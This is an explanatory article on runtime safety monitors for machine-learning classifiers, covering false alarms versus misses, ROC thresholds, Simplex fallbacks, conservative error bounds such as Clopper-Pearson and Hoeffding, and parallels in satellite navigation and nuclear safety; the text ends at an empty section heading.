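# Conservative error estimates and false alarms in safety monitors for machine learning

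## What does a safety monitor do, and how can it be wrong?

A safety monitor is a component that watches a machine learning system while it runs and raises an alarm when the system's output looks too unreliable to act on. Here the system is a classifier, a learned model that assigns each input to one of several categories. For example, it might label a camera image "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". An alarm triggers a fallback, a safer but less useful behaviour such as braking, stopping, switching to a simpler program or asking a person to decide. Researchers have built monitors of this kind for cars, drones and aircraft.

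Machine learning systems still need safety monitors after they have been tested for release. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), gives several reasons. Developers train a classifier on examples instead of writing out a specification, so nobody can state exactly where its competence ends. Its inner workings are hard to trace, and there are far too many possible images to test. A neural network can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so its confidence score alone can't be trusted. The survey gives two main requirements for a monitor, apart from running fast enough on the available hardware, and meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. The monitor must keep the system out of dangerous states, and it must preserve availability, the share of time or tasks in which the system does its job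 and is not in fallback.

### Classifier, monitor and fallback

A monitor can check for problems at several points. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use three monitors in sequence with a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range of approaches the system was designed for. The second measures four simple properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and rejects the image if any of them is at the extremes of the values in the training images. The third checks values from inside the model after it has processed the image, and rejects the result if they fall outside the range that accompanied correct detections in training.

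Only the last of these monitors checks for signs of an actual error. The other two check for unfamiliar circumstances, but a model can still be right in those, and it can also make errors in familiar circumstances.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that detection alone cannot prevent harm, and that a machine which stops safely has still not done its task. Finding a good fallback is often harder than detecting the problem. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the usual fallback is a simpler control program that does not use the suspect model, but few such programs exist for machines that depend on vision. Designers of these machines tend instead to hand control to a human driver or trigger emergency braking. A driver may need more time than the situation allows, and a sudden stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. *Connected Dependability Cage*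 (2026) describes another option for automated vehicles. When a monitor detects objects unlike those in the training data, the vehicle switches to a second perception path that uses no AI. It also stores the sensor data for later retraining.

### The older form: Simplex

Engineers used this arrangement long before they applied it to machine learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wrote about factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt the whole operation. Their Simplex architecture let operators install new control software on a running system, with a trusted safety controller ready to take over if the new software malfunctioned. They demonstrated it with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant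 correction. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it ran, but the bugs could not make the balancing worse than before.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. A fast program that nobody has proved correct sorts a list, and bubble sort, which is slow but proven correct, serves as the backup. The fast program may reorder the list but not change its contents, and a simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct and usually fast. The paper's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within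 the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the modern form of Simplex. It combines a high-performance controller that carries no guarantee, a high-assurance controller that may perform less well, and a decision module that switches between them. The module also switches back once the system is safe and stable. The controller without a guarantee can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016 and the jet went into a dive. An automatic ground-avoidance system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Some work on systems with learned components still starts from Simplex, for instance *Assuring Learning-Enabled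 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

A short program can check whether a list is in order, and the laws of motion predict whether a jet will hit the ground, but no comparably simple check exists for whether a sign in a photograph really reads 50. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) that in most cases neither another sensor nor conventional software can confirm an image classifier's output. Developers therefore often build the monitor from the same training data as the classifier. Such a monitor relies on statistical resemblance and makes mistakes of its own.

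### Four outcomes

For example, a car might have a camera and a traffic-sign classifier, with slowing down as its fallback. In testing, the classifier misclassified 5 of 1,000 independent images. "Independent" means that the images were kept out of training and are not near-copies of one another. A thousand frames of one sign from one drive would be much weaker evidence. Dario and colleagues similarly never let the same runway appear in both the training and validation sets of their landing images.

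In reality some misreadings matter more than others. Taking a 50 sign for an 80 sign is worse than confusing two kinds of parking sign. To keep the example simple, count every misread sign as a hazardous situation and every correctly read sign as a harmless one. Now add a monitor, with invented results, and sort the 1,000 images by what happened:

| | Classifier wrong (hazardous) | Classifier right (harmless) |
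|---|---|---|
| **Monitor raises an alarm** | Justified alarm: 4 | False alarm: 50 |
| **Monitor stays silent** | Miss: 1 | Justified silence: 945 |

Three measures follow from the table, and each divides by a different total.

- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless situations in which the monitor raises an alarm: 50 out of 995, or about 5%.
- The **miss rate** is the share of hazardous situations in which it raises none: 1 out of 5, or 20%.
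- **Alarm precision** is the share of alarms that are justified: 4 out of 54, or about 7%.

The monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% but a precision of only 7%, because misread signs are so rare that false alarms on harmless images far outnumber correct alarms. Availability is about 95%, since the car slows down for 54 signs in 1,000.

Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error, while machine learning researchers call them false positives and false negatives. What counts as a false alarm also depends on what the researcher counts as a hazard. Many published monitors are designed to detect unusual inputs, so their reported false alarm rate is the share of familiar images that they flag, whether or not the classifier would have misread them.

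In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on several image collections, including German traffic signs in 43 categories. They measured both whether each monitor recognised unusual images and whether the classifier and monitor together did better than the classifier alone. They scored performance on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. On familiar traffic-sign images, the classifier alone scored 0.96. With a monitor that could cancel its answers, the score fell to between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the monitor. The classifier was small and of an old design, and the researchers had to choose some of the monitors' settings themselves, so these figures are a poor guide to what a carefully tuned monitor can achieve. But they do show that a monitor can cancel more correct answers than wrong ones.

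### The threshold and the ROC curve

Most monitors do not produce a bare yes or no. They compute a score for each input, and an alarm follows when the score reaches a fixed value, the threshold. Suppose that the traffic-sign monitor gives each image a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a more suspicious image. (Some monitors use the classifier's confidence instead. The direction is then reversed, and a *low* value sets off the alarm.) The designers can run the same 1,000 images through the same monitor and move only the threshold. The figures are again invented:

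| Threshold | Misread signs caught | Miss rate | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 10 of 995 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 40% | 20 of 995 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 4 of 5 | 20% | 50 of 995 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 400 of 995 | 40% |

Plotting these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, and the vertical axis is the share of hazardous situations caught, which is 1 minus the miss rate. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that no alarm sounds, and ends in the top right corner, where every input raises an alarm. A monitor that raised alarms at random would trace the diagonal between these corners. If it flagged 30% of all images, it would flag 30% of the misread signs and 30% of the correctly read ones. A better monitor has a curve that bends towards the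 top left corner.

The table also shows why moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. Lowering it keeps every existing alarm and adds new ones. Each new alarm falls either on a misread sign, which lowers the miss rate, or on a correctly read one, which raises the false alarm rate. Raising the threshold does the reverse. In symbols, with *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold:

- false alarm rate(*t*) = P(*s* ≥ *t* | harmless)
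- miss rate(*t*) = P(*s* < *t* | hazardous)

As the threshold *t* falls, false alarms rise or stay the same, and missed hazards fall or stay the same. If every hazardous input scored higher than every harmless one, some threshold would produce no errors of either kind, but in practice the scores overlap. To reduce both errors at once, the designers need a better score, perhaps from an extra sensor or a better-trained monitor, which would change the curve relating false alarms to missed hazards.

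Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. As Ferreira and colleagues explain in the 2025 survey, this is the probability that a hazardous input receives a higher score than a harmless one. It is 0.5 for random alarms and 1 for perfect separation. The area is useful for comparing monitors but not for choosing a threshold, because it does not depend on any particular one. Another common measure is the share of hazardous inputs caught when the threshold is set so that 95% of harmless inputs pass. For the traffic-sign monitor, that share is 80%.

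The best point on the curve depends on the consequences of each error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 system with lift doors. An unnecessary pull-up interrupts a fighter pilot's mission, so the F-16 system must produce very few false alarms. A lift door must hardly ever miss a person standing in the way, but false alarms are more acceptable because people can take the stairs if the door reopens for no reason.

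A designer who cares only about misses ends up in the top right corner of the curve. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) notes that a monitor that flags every input makes the neural network safe, although the performance is bad. A car with such a monitor would slow down at every sign, which it could do without a classifier. Real monitors can come close to this. One test in the 2021 benchmark mixed Belgian signs with the German ones the classifier was trained to recognize. One monitor missed practically none of the Belgian signs, but it also flagged 99% of the German ones.

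### Two places for caution

A designer can err on the safe side in two places, which are easy to confuse because they may have the same effect on the road.

The designer can build caution into the error estimate. The traffic-sign classifier's true error rate is the share of signs it would misread under the conditions of the test, and nobody knows it exactly. The classifier misread 5 of 1,000 test images, so the best estimate, with no safety margin, is 0.5%. The designer may instead use a conservative bound, a figure chosen so that the true error rate exceeds it only with a small, stated probability. If that probability is 5%, the bound is a little over 1%.

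The other place to add caution is the threshold. Suppose the monitor's score is the estimated error rate for the current conditions, and the car slows down when the score exceeds 0.8%. The car drives on if the monitor uses the best estimate of 0.5%, but slows down if it uses the conservative bound. The designer could also make the car slow down by keeping the best estimate and lowering the threshold to 0.4%.

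The two cars behave differently once the developers collect more evidence. Suppose they test 10,000 images and find 50 errors. The best estimate is still 0.5%, but the conservative bound shrinks to about 0.63%. The car with the cautious estimate now drives on, because the bound is below its threshold of 0.8%. The car with the cautious threshold of 0.4% still slows down, and further testing will change that only if it brings the best estimate below 0.4%. The extra evidence helps the first car because its caution reflects what the designer does not know about the classifier, whereas the second car's caution reflects how much risk the designer is willing to accept.

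Bensalem and colleagues write the statistical guarantee they want for a monitored system as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, which means that the error is at most ε with confidence of at least 1 − δ. In the example with 1,000 images, ε is a little over 1% and δ is 5%. The formula describes only the estimate and does not set the error rate at which a car should slow down.

Designers can also be cautious in both places, and then the margins add up. Hobbs and colleagues describe the equivalent in flight control. Methods for calculating which states are safe often give a region much smaller than the true one, and engineers may then add a buffer inside that region. The F-16 system lets the pilot change the buffer in flight. A normal setting suits most flying, and a minimum setting allows low-level flight with fewer unwanted pull-ups but less protection.

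## Why overstate a classifier's risk on purpose?

The car in the traffic-sign example slowed down when the estimated error rate exceeded 0.8%, a figure picked only for illustration. Decision theory offers a way to derive the figure from costs. Write *C_f* for the cost of a false alarm, *C_m* for the cost of a miss, and *p* for the probability that the classifier is wrong about the sign ahead. Suppose that justified alarms and justified silence cost nothing. An alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_f*, because the car slows down for nothing whenever the classifier is right. Silence has an expected cost of *p* × *C_m*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

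*p* > *C_f* / (*C_f* + *C_m*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The 0.8% in the example corresponds to a ratio of about 124 to 1. *C_f* has to cover every possible consequence of a false alarm, including accidents if the fallback is dangerous.

### Unequal costs justify only a low threshold

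The cost rule already accounts for a miss being so much worse than a false alarm, so rounding the error rate up as well would count that difference twice. With equal costs the threshold would be 50%, and the 1,000 to 1 ratio lowers it to 0.1%. The rule gives the lowest expected cost only if *p* is the designer's actual estimate, with nothing added.

For a single decision, even uncertainty about the error rate is no reason to overstate the risk. Suppose extensive tests show that one classifier misreads 0.08% of signs. The designer is less sure about a second classifier, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it misreads 0.02% of signs and a 10% chance that it misreads 0.62%. Its average error rate is also 0.08%. Both classifiers are equally likely to misread the next sign, so the expected loss is the same and both cars should drive on.

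A Bayesian designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which error rates seemed plausible before testing. The designer then updates the distribution with the test results and acts on its average. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used Bayesian methods for its first "eyes-off" driving system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Their average failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, so even the sensor that missed none gets a failure probability of about 0.1%. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, and combining the averages gives a failure probability of about 1 in 90,000 for the whole arrangement.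 Testing the arrangement as a single unit would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same figure.

This calculation treats the three sensors as independent. Two copies of the same sensor would share one unknown failure rate. If the sensor had passed all 1,000 encounters, the chance of both copies missing a pedestrian would be about twice the product of their average failure rates, even if they failed independently at the shared rate. Averages are enough for one classifier and one decision, but they can understate the risk when several components depend on the same unknown quantity.

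### Why designers inflate the estimate anyway

The Bayesian answer needs a prior that people trust and test data that represent the road. Often one or both are missing.

A classifier can do well in a short test by luck. One that misreads 1% of signs has about a 7% chance of making 5 errors or fewer in 1,000 images, which would make its error rate look like half its true value or less. The problem is most obvious when a test finds no errors. After 1,000 images, the observed error rate is then 0%, the Bayesian average is about 0.1% if every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, and the conservative bound at 95% confidence is about 0.3%. With costs of 1,000 to 1, the car would drive on using the first figure, barely drive on using the second, and slow down using the third.

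**Tuning on the test data.** Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true error rate of 1%, and reports the one that does best on the same 1,000 test images. If the versions make their errors independently, there is about a 74% chance that the best one makes 5 errors or fewer. A conservative bound calculated in the usual way doesn't correct for this selection. It should fall below the true error rate at most 5% of the time, but for the selected version it would do so about 44% of the time. In practice the versions tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the effect smaller. An extra margin can partly offset the underestimate, but testing on new images is better.

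A designer who doesn't know the conditions in which a classifier will be used may add a margin to its measured error rate. Bensalem and colleagues define the error rate by weighting each input by its probability of occurring in use. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. The same classifier therefore has different error rates under different conditions. If it misreads 0.2% of signs by day and 3% at night, its error rate is 0.48% on a test set with one night image in ten, but 1.6% for a driver who does half of her driving in the dark. More test images with the same mixture would make the 0.48% more precise but no closer to 1.6%. The designer can't work out from the test statistics how large the margin should be.

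A regulator, an insurer or a car buyer who relies on a claim about a classifier's risk may have no reason to share the designer's prior. They can more easily agree on a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's prior, such as a conservative bound.

The guarantee can lead to a different decision from the average. Suppose a regulator must approve one of the two classifiers above for a whole fleet that will read a million signs. The first will misread about 800 signs, and the second will misread either about 200 or about 6,200. If the second turns out to be poor, every car in the fleet will have the same fault. A regulator who accepts at most a 5% chance that the error rate exceeds 0.1% can approve the first and must reject the second. This protects the public from the bad case, but there is a 90% chance that the rejected classifier would have made only a quarter as many errors as the first.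 A designer who trusts the 90% figure and cares only about the expected number of errors, which is about 800 for both, has no reason to prefer either classifier.

### Taking the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between an average estimate and a guaranteed bound. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it to assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants. An assessor often has some relevant evidence, for instance about the quality of the development process, but not enough to specify a complete prior. With this method, the assessor has to specify only the parts of the prior that they can defend.

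*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) sets out the procedure for software that acts only on demand. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into a few ranges and states how likely each range is. Many priors fit these statements, because the assessor has not said how the probability is spread within a range. The assessor updates each of these priors with the test results and reports the least favourable answer. This answer is the worst support that the permitted priors can give to a claim, in the terms of *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

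Salako and Muhammad compare the conservative method with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They calculate how many demands the software must handle without a failure to support the claim that it has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With the uniform prior, it must handle 4,602. The conservative method uses only three facts from that prior: how likely the failure probability is to be below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. It requires 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

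The difference arises because the worst prior puts nearly all of its weight on a single failure probability, about 1 in 4,200. Software with a much higher failure probability would be unlikely to have succeeded so many times, and software with a much lower one would be unlikely to fail in the next 46 demands. The uniform prior allows the weight to be concentrated between these extremes because it gives failure probabilities below 1 in 10,000 a combined weight of only 0.01%. An assessor with good evidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 could give that range more weight and might need far fewer tests.

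A single failure raises the requirements to 9,229 demands with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the conservative method. Developers would normally repair the fault and might want to restart the count. Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Teams face the same choice whenever they retrain a classifier on the images it got wrong.

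The method has weaknesses. If the assessor's statements don't rule out bad software strongly enough, one failure can make the claim impossible to support, no matter how many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, so an assessor can't reuse a conservative figure for a different purpose. Their calculation also assumes that failures are independent, although earlier work found that small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

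### Protection levels in satellite navigation

Aircraft have relied on deliberately inflated error bounds for more than twenty years. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put into service in 2003, broadcasts corrections to GPS signals and bounds on the remaining errors. The receiver on board uses these to calculate a protection level, a distance that the error in the aircraft's calculated position should almost never exceed. If the protection level is greater than the alert limit, which is the largest position error allowed at the current stage of flight, the receiver shows the pilot that the approach is unavailable. A less demanding approach, with guidance to the left and right but not up and down, may still be available.

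The protection level is a conservative bound, the alert limit is a threshold, and the less demanding approach is a fallback. The *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008) gives these figures for LPV-200, an approach in which satellite guidance brings the aircraft down to 200 feet above the ground:

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
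| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Position error beyond the protection level without a timely warning (integrity) | 2 in 10 million per approach of 150 seconds |
| Unexpected loss of service (continuity) | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Time to alert | 6.2 seconds |

The aviation rules set separate limits on undetected errors and lost service. An approach contains ten 15-second periods, so the continuity limit allows about 400 times as many interruptions per approach as the integrity limit allows undetected errors. Under the cost rule, a designer could accept a few more misses in return for far fewer false alarms. The aviation rules forbid that exchange once the integrity limit is reached, no matter how many false alarms it would prevent.

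Designers divide the budgets further. A study group working on future satellite navigation for the FAA gave half of the integrity budget to vertical errors. It gave only half of the continuity budget to false alerts from the aircraft's own checks, because the official figure has to cover interruptions from every cause.

Continuity measures only unexpected losses of service that was available. If the protection level is already too high when the approach begins, the loss counts as lower availability instead, and this is how inflated bounds cause most of their harm. In 2008, vertical errors were below about 1.6 m 95% of the time, while calculated protection levels at the monitored sites were between 16 and 28 m. LPV-200 was available in about 90% of the contiguous United States. According to the *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard*, it would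 have been available everywhere at all times if the protection level had matched the largest error on record, about 12 m. Fully automatic landing needs a protection level of 12 m or less, so pilots could not use the system for it, although the record suggested that it would have been safe.

A protection level has to hold in all but about one approach in several million. Ordinary errors are a poor guide to such rare events, so they don't show that the bound was ten times too large. If errors followed a bell curve, a 95% figure of 1.6 m would imply that only one error in ten million exceeded about 4.4 m. But vertical errors of more than 10 m had occurred at two of the 24 monitored sites, so a bound based on the bell curve would have been far too low.

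The bounds are still much larger than the errors, but they now reduce availability less. In the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, the 95% vertical errors at sites in the contiguous United States ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 m. The 99th percentiles of the vertical protection levels, which are the bounds on those errors, ranged from 20 to 31 m. LPV-200 was still available between 99.46% and 100% of the time. A bound of 31 m hardly restricts an operation with an alert limit of 35 m, but it rules out one with a limit of 12 m. The study group for the FAA warned against inflating the bounds further for the next generation of satellite navigation, because too much inflation would make the system available too rarely to be of much use.

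### The same idea with a camera

Researchers are now adapting this method to neural networks that use images of the runway to guide an aircraft. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a network marks known points on the runway, such as its corners, and estimates the uncertainty of each mark. The system then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the marks. To catch faulty marks, it uses a consistency test borrowed from satellite receivers. If one mark doesn't fit the position that the others imply, something is probably wrong.

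A fault can pass this test and still shift the position. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, therefore calculate a protection level that allows for faults the test has missed. They proceed in four steps:

1. They set the threshold of the consistency test from the continuity budget, so that normal noise rarely causes a false alarm.
2. For each mark that might be faulty, they find the direction of error that moves the calculated position most while disturbing the test least.
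3. They find how large such an error could be before the test would miss it too rarely to matter under the integrity budget.
4. They take the worst case over all the marks and add a margin for ordinary noise.

In a simulated approach 1 km from the runway, with only its four corners marked, the protection level for the distance to the runway was more than 400 m. With 30 marks, it fell below 26 m. Using another instrument to measure which way the aircraft was pointing also reduced the protection levels about tenfold. The integrity budget stayed the same throughout, so these reductions came from better information, not from accepting more risk.

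The guarantee still depends on a fault rate that nobody has measured. GPS has a long record of satellite faults, about three a year across all the satellites. No comparable record exists for neural networks that mark runways, so Bruvik and colleagues assume that each mark has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty and that faults occur independently. But fog or a freshly painted runway could spoil several marks at once. If faults are more common than assumed, or tend to occur together, the calculated protection level may be too small despite the worst cases built into it.

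### Does this count the same risk twice?

The main objection to inflated estimates follows from the rule for setting the threshold. Suppose the designer decides that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and sets the threshold at 1/1,001. The designer then doubles the error estimate, *p*, to be safe. The alarm now sounds when 2*p* exceeds 1/1,001, which means when *p* exceeds 1/2,002. That threshold is correct if a miss is 2,001 times as bad as a false alarm. The designer has roughly doubled the weight given to a miss without telling anyone, and a reader who finds "1,000 to 1" in the documents will misunderstand how the car behaves.

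The effect grows when several teams are cautious independently. If one team doubles the measured error rate, another doubles it again for bad weather, a third for worn cameras and a fourth as an extra margin, the estimate is 16 times too high. The car then behaves as if a miss were about 16,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which none of the teams intended.

The objection is hard to answer against a fixed safety factor, but it is weaker against a conservative bound, because the bound shrinks towards the best estimate as test results accumulate. In the traffic-sign example, the bounds make a threshold meant for 1,000 to 1 work like one for about 2,100 to 1 after 1,000 test images and about 1,260 to 1 after 10,000.

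Defenders of conservative bounds can also reply that the objection assumes there is a correct value of *p*. If the classifier made no errors in testing, or if nobody knows how often the car will drive at night, different reasonable priors give different averages, and there may be no neutral figure to double. A regulator's limit on the chance of understating the risk is not a cost ratio, so a designer who uses a bound to meet it has not counted any cost twice. But these replies justify only one explicit margin for what is unknown. They don't justify raising *C_m* because testing was limited and then using a conservative bound for the same reason.

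### The debate in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have argued about the same problem for decades. US rules from 1974 required them to use pessimistic assumptions when calculating what would happen if a broken pipe drained the cooling water from a reactor. One assumption was that the fuel would produce 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard of the time predicted. Even with these assumptions, the calculation had to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

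Critics objected that such calculations did not show how much safety margin a reactor really had. Pessimistic assumptions could also give a false picture of how an accident would unfold, and an assumption that was cautious for one quantity might be optimistic for another. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept an alternative, now usually called "best estimate plus uncertainty". Engineers may use their most realistic model if they work out its uncertainty and show that the reactor will stay within the limits with high probability. In a common version, they run the simulation 59 times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs and take the highest temperature. There is a 95% chance that this temperature is higher than at least 95% of the temperatures the model could produce.

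The newer method therefore also produces a conservative bound, but it adds the caution once, at the end, where a reviewer can see how large it is. Defenders of the older method reply that the 59 runs cover only the uncertainties that someone thought to include. If the model leaves out a physical effect, repeating the simulation won't reveal it. Fixed pessimistic assumptions also take less work to apply and are easier for a regulator to check. Many safety analyses now combine the two methods, which guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency allows. Engineers calculate the physics realistically and state the uncertainty, but keep pessimistic assumptions about which pumps and valves will work during the accident.

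## How is an upper bound on the error rate calculated?

For the traffic-sign classifier, with 5 errors in 1,000 test images, the best estimate is 0.5% and the conservative bound at 95% confidence is about 1.05%. To find the bound, imagine classifiers with higher and higher true error rates taking the same test, and work out how often each would make 5 errors or fewer:

| True error rate | Chance of 5 errors or fewer in 1,000 images |
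|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62% |
| 0.8% | 19% |
| 1.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.05% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 0.3% |

A classifier that misreads 0.8% of signs would do this well about one time in five, so there is little reason to rule that rate out. One that misreads 1.5% would be very unlikely to do this well. The bound is the error rate at which the chance of doing this well falls to exactly 5%. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest error rate consistent with the number of errors observed. The calculation is called the Clopper-Pearson method, after Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1934.

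In symbols, let *k* be the number of errors, *n* the number of images and δ the permitted probability that the bound is too low. The Clopper-Pearson bound *U* is the solution of

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *U*ⁱ (1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of *n*, and each term is the probability of exactly *i* errors. The solution *U* is the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which statistical software can compute. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, 6, 995) returns the bound for the example.

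The way the bound is constructed guarantees that it is too low in at most 5% of tests. If the true error rate is 1%, for example, the bound is too low only when the classifier makes 4 errors or fewer, which happens in 2.9% of tests. This figure is below 5% because errors come in whole numbers, and 5 errors would already put the bound above 1%. For other true error rates, the figure may be closer to 5%.

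The 95% therefore describes how often the method works over many tests, not the probability that this particular classifier's error rate is below 1.05%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, but a Bayesian using a uniform prior would get almost the same upper bound.

The same formula works for anything that either happens or doesn't, including a monitor's misses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies it to a language model that screens inputs for attacks, where *n* is the number of malicious examples and *k* is the number that the model let through. Harmless examples don't count towards *n*, so when hazards are rare, even a large test can leave the bound far above the observed rate. The traffic-sign monitor in the first example was tested on 1,000 images, but only 5 were misread signs. It missed 1 of those 5, so its observed miss rate is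 20%, but the 95% upper bound is about 66%.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound

Another common method uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. It adds a margin to the observed error rate:

*k*/*n* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

For 5 errors in 1,000 images at 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the bound is about 4.4%, four times as high as the Clopper-Pearson bound. Both bounds are valid. They differ because Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of images and the confidence, and not on the number of errors. It has to be wide enough for the error rates that are hardest to measure, which are those near 50%. In a test of 1,000 images, the observed rate of a classifier that is wrong half the time typically lands about 1.6 points away from the truth. For a classifier that is wrong 0.5% of the time, the typical deviation is only 0.2 points.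 The Clopper-Pearson bound takes advantage of this, so the gap between the two methods is largest for good classifiers:

| Errors in 1,000 images | Clopper-Pearson, 95% | Hoeffding, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 4.4% |
| 500 | 52.6% | 53.9% |

*Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on planning motion under uncertainty, contains a short proof that the Clopper-Pearson margin is never larger than Hoeffding's. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is *U* = *k*/*n* + *a*, where *a* is the margin. By definition, a classifier with error rate *U* makes *k* or fewer errors with probability exactly δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, this probability is at most exp(−2*na*²). So δ ≤ exp(−2*na*²), and solving for *a* gives *a* ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)), which is Hoeffding's margin.

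Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for quantities that are not simply right or wrong, provided they have a known minimum and maximum. The margin is then proportional to the difference between them. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers trained by trial and error, and calculated lower bounds on the average reward they would earn. In one navigation task, a controller averaged about 26 points over 10,000 simulated runs, but the guaranteed average was about −273, which is correct but too low to base a decision on. The margin of about 300 points implies that the calculation allowed for rewards spread over a range of about 20,000.

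### When a test finds no errors

With no errors, the equation for the Clopper-Pearson bound shrinks to a single term, the chance that a classifier with error rate *U* gets all *n* images right:

(1 − *U*)ⁿ = δ

For small error rates, the solution is close to ln(1/δ)/*n*. At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3 divided by the number of images. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to readers of medical studies in 1983. The 59 simulation runs in nuclear engineering come from the same equation, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

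Under this rule, demonstrating a very low error rate requires many tests. An error rate of one in a million needs about 3 million tests without an error, which would take a team photographing 1,000 different signs a day a little over eight years. For a rate of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that 3 billion runs are needed. The paper proposes proving mathematically that a program is correct for most inputs and sampling only the rest. If the unproved inputs make up one in a thousand of those that occur in use, the failure rate among them need only be below one in a million, and 3 million runs on them are enough. But such a proof needs a specification, which an image classifier lacks.

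With one error, the test needs about 4.7 million images instead of 3 million, and with two it needs 6.3 million. GS and colleagues give similar figures for a much weaker claim, that a controller fails in at most 5% of runs, at 90% confidence. Supporting that claim takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 184 with five and 1,202 with fifty. A mediocre controller is more likely to pass the longer tests because they allow a higher observed failure rate, up to 4.2% in the test with 1,202 runs compared with zero in the test with 45.

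Higher confidence costs much less than a lower error rate. These are the bounds after 1,000 images with no errors:

| Confidence | Chance that the bound is too low | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 0.30% |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 0.46% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.69% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.92% |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% makes a misleading bound 500 times less likely, but only triples the bound if testing found no errors. With 5 errors, the bound rises from 1.05% to about 1.9%. A designer can therefore guard against bad luck in testing without raising the bound very much. A higher confidence level doesn't correct for test images that don't resemble the road.

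### Exact and approximate intervals

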